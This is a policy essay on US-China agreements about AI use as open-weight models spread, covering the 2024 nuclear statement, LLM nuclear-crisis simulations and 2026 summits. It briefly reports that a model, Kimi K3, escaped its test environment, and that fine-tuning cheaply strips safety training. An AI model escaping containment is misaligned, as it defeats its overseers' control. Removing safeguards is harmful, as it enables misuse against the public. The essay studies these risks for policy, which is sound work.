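# Agreements between the United States and China on how AI may be used, once open models have spread

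## Why agreements turn from models to uses

The United States and China have made each other a few public promises about artificial intelligence. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold further talks on AI "guardrails". Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that American media had expected the summit to take up the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, meaning people and groups that work for no government. No leader offered on either occasion to limit how capable his country's AI systems may become.

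Arms control between rivals has more often limited objects than uses. Negotiators count missiles or warheads, which works because these are expensive to build and cannot be copied instantly. An AI model is a file, so although training a strong one takes a great deal of money and hardware, copying it costs almost nothing, and some of the strongest are free for anyone to download. Two governments cannot make such a model scarce by agreement, but they can still agree on what they will not do with it.

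A model's weights are the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually without the training data, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China publish the weights of their main models. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but has published the weights of some others, including the gpt-oss family.

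### What publication does to a model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports that the open model is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. OpenAI could ask the site to remove the file, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

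Safeguards work little better once a model's weights are public. Developers filter what goes into and comes out of a closed model, and they train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a few dozen training examples and minutes of training are enough. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts, and added that users who host such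 a model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it does on the test.

The developer of an open model also can't see who is using it. A company that runs a closed model can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are released.

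Researchers have tried to build protections that survive modification of the model. "Unlearning" methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the results so far are poor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art versions. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, which seems to work for some of the biology behind weapons. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether it can work for hacking, because the knowledge attackers need is so hard to separate from the knowledge defenders need.

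*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that safeguards can be removed from closed models too, since researchers stripped them from GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. The objection is correct, and it is a reason not to treat closed models as safe. But OpenAI can withdraw a fine-tuning service, which it could not do with a model file it had published.

### A lead of a few months

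This matters to negotiators because open models are months, not years, behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into one index of capability, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on the index was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports, using a different index, that the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

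The gap between open and closed models varies considerably by field. On a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The gap is larger in hacking. AISI's tests put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

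The true lag may be longer than the headline figure of four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may reach a given score well before they release the model that achieves it. The lag may therefore be eight months, and longer for some skills.

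Even eight months is a short time for diplomacy. Suppose the two governments agreed that only a few supervised companies may have models as capable as today's best closed model. Publishers of open weights would reach that level within the year, quite possibly before the negotiators had finished defining it. The limit could last longer only if both governments also stopped their own companies from publishing weights. Chinese restraint would matter most now, since by Raschka's count the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

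Some capability limits (restrictions on building, possessing or releasing AI systems above some level of ability) may still be possible. A limit set above the level of any system yet published might hold if Washington and Beijing enforced it on every laboratory within their reach. But once someone has published a system at a given level, no later agreement can make that level rare again.

### Building, possessing, releasing, using

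An agreement about AI can restrict building a model, possessing it, releasing it to others, or using it. Publishing a model affects each of these restrictions, and Kimi K3 is an example. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July 2026 and then put its weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

A ban on building Kimi K3 would now forbid something that has already happened. It could bind only whatever Moonshot trains next.

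Whether a government can control possession of a published model is harder to judge, and commentators disagree. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government could still outlaw a published model that failed a safety assessment. Most users get their weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The ban would push the model underground, and ordinary businesses would not use it there. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls enforcement futile, and the reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disputes, expects bad actors abroad to download the weights anyway.

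Hardware requirements give MacCarthy some support. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a set-up by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that runs it on 64 or more specialised data-centre chips. Most people who hold a copy therefore cannot run it. But this barrier is temporary, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less. A ban on possession would thus reduce casual use but would not stop determined users, including foreign armies and intelligence services, which are the main concern of an agreement between states. MacCarthy sees the main limit of a ban as the fact that it stops at the border, and he proposes cooperation with China as the remedy.

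Controls on a model's release work only before its weights are published, so it is too late to apply them to Kimi K3. Before releasing the weights of K3's successor, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), though no government required this. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered mandatory restrictions, from export controls to staged release, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* also warns that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not restrict their own developers. MacCarthy reports that, as of August 2026, the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excluded open ones.

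Of the four, use is the only one about which a government can promise as much after a model is published as before. A promise never to let an AI system order a nuclear launch commits a government to the same thing whether one laboratory has the model or a million people do.

### Who promises, and who acts

A use-based commitment is a promise about what AI will or will not be used for. There are two kinds, which are easily confused. In a promise of self-restraint, a state limits how its own agencies, such as its armed forces and intelligence services, use AI. The 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions is an example. A state can keep such a promise no matter how many other people have the model, because it only needs its own officials to obey.

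In a promise to police, a state agrees to stop people under its jurisdiction from doing something. Security Council Resolution 1540, for example, requires this of United Nations members to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Open weights seriously weaken such a promise, because the state has to find private users whom even the developer can no longer see, and it may try in good faith and fail. The other state then has to decide whether that failure is a breach. Governments that hire or tolerate private hackers have a strong incentive to keep the answer unclear.

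Both kinds assume that somebody chose the harmful act. That is true of misuse, where a person or government intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it, but not of misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developers nor its users intended. MacCarthy mentions a report by cybersecurity researchers that Kimi K3 escaped their test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. If it had broken into a foreign network, the network's owners would have seen an intrusion from abroad and could not easily have told whether anyone had ordered it. A state that had promised not to attack such networks could truthfully say that it had not chosen to attack this one.

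The legal form of an agreement matters less than one might expect. A treaty binds its parties in international law, and an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. It can take effect the day leaders announce it, which helps when the technology shifts every few months, but a successor can drop it about as quickly. Loke and Casper argue that cooperation on open models "need not begin with a formal treaty" and propose starting with a working group of technical experts.

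### What speaks for promises about use, and the first objection

Promises about use are appealing largely because neither side has to give up a model or slow down a company. Loke and Casper point out that both governments want open models to flourish. The United States endorses them in its AI Action Plan, and China has built them into its industrial strategy. A limit on release would conflict with both policies, but a ban on a particular act would not. Such a ban also need not go out of date when the next model appears, because it is defined by the act rather than by a benchmark score.

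Loke and Casper see a further advantage in openness, since researchers anywhere can inspect published weights without having to trust the other government. But this helps less with agreements on use, because researchers who inspect the weights can learn what a model can do but can't tell what a ministry is doing with its copy.

The first objection to such promises is that everyone keeps the models needed to break them. Cheating on a missile limit requires building missiles, which takes time and may show up on satellite images, whereas a state that already has an AI model can break a promise about its use just by giving an order. Private users have made no promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many of them lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but a few highly motivated ones are enough to cause concern.

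For models already in circulation, the objection does little to support a different kind of agreement, because no agreement could take those means away. It has more force for the next generation, because governments can still act before those weights are released, and promises about use would not justify failing to try. How much a promise restrains anyone who keeps the means to break it is uncertain. States have made such promises before, about poison gas, submarines and commercial hacking, with very different results. Four things explain much of the difference: whether the promise binds only a government's own agencies or also the people under its jurisdiction, what act it names and how much room the wording leaves, whether the other side could detect a breach, and what consequences the violator would face.

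## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had not made such a statement before. The commitment is one sentence long, and a state can keep it without changing anything it already does, so it may have little practical effect.

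### From Woodside to Lima

A year earlier, in November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, the China scholar Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI in nuclear command and control. This term covers the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. At Woodside, the presidents agreed to start talks on AI risk and safety. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

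The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly, though accounts differ on what they covered. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, and that the Chinese dismissed it as academic and turned to US export controls. ThePrint reported after the Lima summit that the Geneva talks had probably not touched on nuclear weapons decisions.

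These accounts may describe different parts of one meeting. The delegations did not settle the nuclear question in any of them, so the Lima statement probably came from other contacts. The two governments' separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled by then.

China was still resisting an agreement a few weeks before the Lima summit. At the press briefing after the summit, recorded in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked what had changed since China refused to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, but did not explain why. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also mentions months of reported resistance. Beijing's reasons are unclear, but Sullivan later told the Los Angeles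 Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

### Reading the sentence

Each government recorded the agreement in its own published account of the meeting, and the two presidents signed no joint document. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words, except that it says the presidents "stressed" the need rather than affirmed it.

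The surrounding text differs more. In the American readout, the leaders also agreed to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese readout omits these points and has only the lines about international cooperation and "AI for good". But the ministry issued a second text later the same day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes all the missing points, so their omission from the first doesn't show that Beijing rejected them.

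Neither government's version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, so the reader has to infer the connection from the sentences before and after it. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

The sentence does not commit the two governments to much. Affirming a need to do something is not quite promising to do it. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would state an agreement, but the readout says "affirmed", which is weaker than "agreed". The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision in both countries, so neither government had to change anything.

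"Human control" has no agreed definition. It could describe a decision by a president who questions advisers and examines the evidence, or by an official who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Diplomats have argued about its meaning for years in the talks on autonomous weapons without settling it.

The statement's most important limit is that it calls for human control only over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. It does not cover early warning, intelligence, the choice of targets or the advice that reaches the leader. Many summaries have blurred this. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described the two sides as agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a far bigger promise.

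Even what counts as the decision is unclear. Suppose a leader orders in peacetime that a machine should retaliate automatically if an attack destroys the capital. A person would have made a decision months or years in advance, and a machine would later determine that the conditions for launch had been met. The two governments could disagree about whether this was human control or a breach, and the text would not settle the dispute. The text also provides no penalty for a breach and no way to check compliance, which is hard to do for any promise of this kind.

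### A launch decision, step by step

How much the statement's narrow scope matters depends on the steps that lead a leader to order a nuclear launch. These steps differ between countries and are partly secret, but the broad sequence is well known.

Before a decision to launch nuclear weapons, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track any missiles, and officers judge whether the signals mean an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Either government could give that judgement to an AI system without breaching the Lima statement.

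Intelligence analysts then work on questions that sensors can't answer, such as who fired, why, and whether more will follow. Language models can already summarise reports and draft assessments for these analysts, but they can also make things up. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran, an intelligence report fabricated by an AI system almost led to war with China. That episode did not involve a nuclear launch decision, but a similar report could reach a leader who was considering one.

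The leader's staff then present options, most of which planners prepare long in advance. The statement doesn't cover the use of AI at this stage either. An AI system could help choose targets, estimate casualties or predict how the enemy would respond, and in a crisis it could also rank the options and recommend one.

A person has to decide only at this point. After that, staff must authenticate and transmit the order, and crews must carry it out. The Lima sentence probably does not cover these steps, because they come after the decision. It is unclear whether "control over the decision" includes being able to recall the order.

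A government could use AI at every stage except the decision to use nuclear weapons and still be consistent with the statement. Whether the leader making that decision is in control depends on how much time they have and how far they trust the system. A leader with hours to spare can ask for the raw data and a second opinion, but one who expects missiles to land within minutes has to rely on what the system has produced. If AI wrote the warning, the assessment and the recommendation, the leader's decision may amount to approving what it wrote.

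AI may still be worth using at some stages, since a better warning system might produce fewer false alarms and a leader could be worse off without it. A promise covering all of nuclear command would have to separate helpful uses from dangerous ones. After the Woodside summit, the two governments took a year to agree on a single sentence, which doesn't address that distinction.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

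The statement allows AI to advise, so the kind of advice it gives matters. No one outside government can test the systems that the American or Chinese armed forces use, but researchers have tested commercial models in simulated nuclear crises.

The best-known of these experiments is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

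In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, a side threatened a strategic strike. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Full strategic nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's moves.

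In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious, and a real nuclear crisis usually has a deadline. However, Payne warns that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

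The results need careful interpretation. In the paper, 95 percent is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, and Panda and Reddie (2026) restate it that way in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes it as the share of games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Payne's counts also seem to include moves that the accident rule made more escalatory, since he counts GPT-5.2's two strategic wars that way. He calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The countries are invented, every game has a winner, and some briefings told a model that its opportunity might not come again.

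A more basic problem with using this experiment to judge the Lima statement is that Payne's models played leaders, a role the statement rules out for machines. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more.

A later study comes closer to that role. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action to a real country. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and gave every prompt to every model five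 times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

The models looked far more restrained here, each recommending the use of nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear options least often and Zhipu's GLM most often, and both are Chinese models.

Part of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent comes from different ways of counting. Payne counted the games with at least one nuclear strike, and each game had about 31 choices on average. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of a strike, a little under half of such games would have at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent that was also escalating, while those in the benchmark answered a single question.

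Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem in an adviser than aggressive ones. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. DeepSeek's model did so on 42 percent. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

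The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a language's cultural associations can make models more restrained. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. It would be useful to know whether Chinese has the same effect, since staff in Washington and Beijing could ask the same open model the same question and get different advice.

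Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark's multiple-choice questions leave out things a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so the results don't show whether people would have been steadier or more peaceful. Neither experiment tested what a human leader does after receiving the advice. Still, both experiments suggest that it is unsafe to ignore the part of the process the Lima statement leaves open.

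### Wider promises, and who refused them

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment than the one in Lima. They pledged to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and advice leaders receive before they decide. An early version of the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and invited other countries to join, contained a similar sentence, but the final version left it out.

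According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now declared in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These declarations mainly cover the final decision.

On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. The Lima sentence does not cover these systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China must therefore have done one or the other. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions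 on Military Use of AI*.

The vote is some evidence that Washington and Beijing will promise human control only when they give up nothing by doing so, but the resolution was also about disarmament. The preamble of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Nuclear-armed states tend to vote against such language whatever else a text contains. The Trump administration also objects to global rules on AI in general. It opposed a second resolution adopted the same day, on military AI more broadly, because it feared this could lead to centralised global control of the technology. China was not among the ten states that opposed that resolution or abstained on it.

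The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes Resolution 80/23 as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. That seems fair, since the resolution is not binding and the nuclear-armed states did not vote for it. The Lima sentence is much less demanding, but the United States and China both accepted it.

### Did the promise cost anything?

Sullivan defended the statement as a place to start and never claimed that it had averted a danger. When a reporter in Lima asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in either field. In 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that Lima had been "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could do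 something about AI together.

MacCarthy and Schonander are less enthusiastic about the statement. They think each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and would have done so whatever the other did. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. MacCarthy and Schonander don't mean this as a criticism, and they suggest that later talks on AI could produce similar statements.

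The claim is almost certainly right about the United States, which had made the wider pledge in 2022. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Before Woodside, an expert quoted by Breaking Defense expected that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from the launch decision. The claim depends more on inference for China. It is hard to imagine Xi handing the most important decision in the country to a machine, but China had not publicly stated the policy before Lima, so outsiders have little to compare the statement with.

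China's long resistance suggests that the promise was a concession of some kind, since Beijing could otherwise have accepted the wording in Seoul. The most likely explanation is that China did not have to change its policy, but announcing it meant accepting an item from Washington's agenda while talks on nuclear arms were making no progress. If so, Sullivan and his critics are describing the same achievement, which was getting Beijing to say publicly something it probably believed already.

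A promise that requires no change when it is made can also become harder to keep later. If faster missiles leave leaders less time to respond, generals in either country may want to automate more of the response, and opponents inside the government could cite the 2024 statement against them. This is speculative, and the statement would have less effect if the automation stayed secret.

Sullivan's larger claim, that Lima opened the way to more, has less support so far. He admitted on the day that he had no assurance that Donald Trump's team would take the statement forward. He told the Los Angeles Times that he urged them during the transition to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. Interest returned in spring 2026, and the paper attributes that to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The earlier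 success in Lima had little to do with it. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Chinese readout affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which War on the Rocks likened to the 2024 statement, although this time the wording did not mention nuclear weapons.

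## The Trump–Xi understandings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments began talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. After the last meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Such a rule would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent's interview is almost the only evidence that they agreed to it.

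### Beijing, May

In Beijing the presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent announced it, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent also told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public to keep it away from hackers.

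A protocol like that could do nothing about open models that people had already downloaded. The Chinese spokesman confirmed the dialogue and spoke in general terms about AI serving human progress, but TAG24 does not quote him on non-state actors.

Little happened over the summer. In early September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that the two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

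When the talks started, different officials ran them than in Geneva in 2024, when the foreign ministry led the Chinese side and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. That channel ended with the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The new dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two meet often, which helps, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks as well. Neither official commands any of the forces whose conduct a military promise would restrict.

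### Washington, September

Bessent and He held a round of trade talks in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. China's Ministry of Commerce counts those talks as the first session of the AI dialogue, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Members of Congress and AI executives wanted Trump to use the summit to negotiate a safety framework. He ruled this out in advance, writing on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said that the development of AI must always be "under human control". The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports both remarks.

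Each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the White House and China's State Council, which match almost clause for clause. Both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

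The other difference is the name of the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text uses "AI". This matters because the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Perhaps Xi only agreed not to object to it. Either way, the two governments described even this small, easily checked agreement differently.

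Neither passage commits either government to refrain from any use of AI. The closest thing to a promise about use is in a separate Chinese account of the leaders' conversation. According to War on the Rocks, that account includes Xi's line about human control and adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Preventing misuse would mean policing private users, but the word "can" does not oblige either country to do so. The line about human control does not specify which systems it covers or who must control them. The American passage on AI contains neither phrase.

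The incident channel was the most concrete result, though it was still mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 10 or 11 November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

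Bessent's "protocol" had become more modest. In September he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*), and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples. In the November speech that Sputnik reported, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Within six months, Bessent had retreated from the stated aim of keeping models out of certain hands to that of comparing safety practices, which the two governments could achieve.

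The second session of the dialogue was due in November. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes still listed it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the session took place.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Bessent described their agreement on CNBC the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions from that interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

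The two versions set different rules. A drone that picks its own targets in the middle of a battle is making military decisions, so part of the first version would require a human to be involved. The second version applies only to the start of an operation, so a general's order to attack that morning would satisfy it.

Beijing's account is vaguer than either. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua. In that remark he did not mention military operations, and he described what the two countries should do rather than what they had agreed. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same words about nuclear weapons.

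The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* indicates that Washington had not released its own account when the first reports from Shenzhen appeared. The following week, the US-government-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military AI. Trump's description was less specific than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. He also said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

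The presidents did sign a text in Shenzhen that day, together with Vladimir Putin. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and Global Times' *Full text* (2026) shows that none mentions AI. In the nuclear point, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks. They did not include a sentence on human control of nuclear launches, though it would have fitted there easily and the United States and China had already accepted one in 2024. Putin would have had to accept it too, so the omission does not prove that Trump or Xi opposed it.

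The two presidents may have agreed on the rule orally. Bessent, who called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, was beside Trump at the start of the meeting. Alternatively, Bessent may have given Xi's usual phrase about human control a more specific meaning. The public record fits the second explanation somewhat better, because Xi had used almost the same phrase in September without tying it to military operations. If that explanation is correct, Beijing could deny having made the promise without contradicting anything it has published.

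### What "major" and "involved" leave open

If Bessent reported the agreement accurately, it is a promise of self-restraint. The spread of open models would not weaken such a promise, but the agreement's wording is a problem.

"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the number of likely deaths or the political consequences. An invasion is major by any of these measures. A single drone strike that kills a head of government involves few troops but has enormous political consequences. An AI agent that shuts down a power grid may involve no troops and kill nobody directly. Each government could therefore honestly classify its own operation as minor and its rival's as major.

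The word "military" is also ambiguous. Coast guards and intelligence agencies carry out much of the activity in disputes at sea and in computer networks, and a government could argue that the rule does not cover them. Missile defence raises a different problem. Some systems must fire within seconds, so their operators switch them on in advance and let them fire automatically. If a ship's automatic defences shot down an aircraft, that might start a war even though nobody had launched an operation.

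A person could be "involved" in an attack by planning it, approving it, or monitoring it on a screen and being able to stop it. The term does not require the person to understand what the system is doing, have time to disagree, or hold any particular rank, so an officer who approves two hundred targets in an hour is involved in all of them.

These gaps matter because China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. He warned that unless somebody defines which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The second version of Bessent's rule would allow this.

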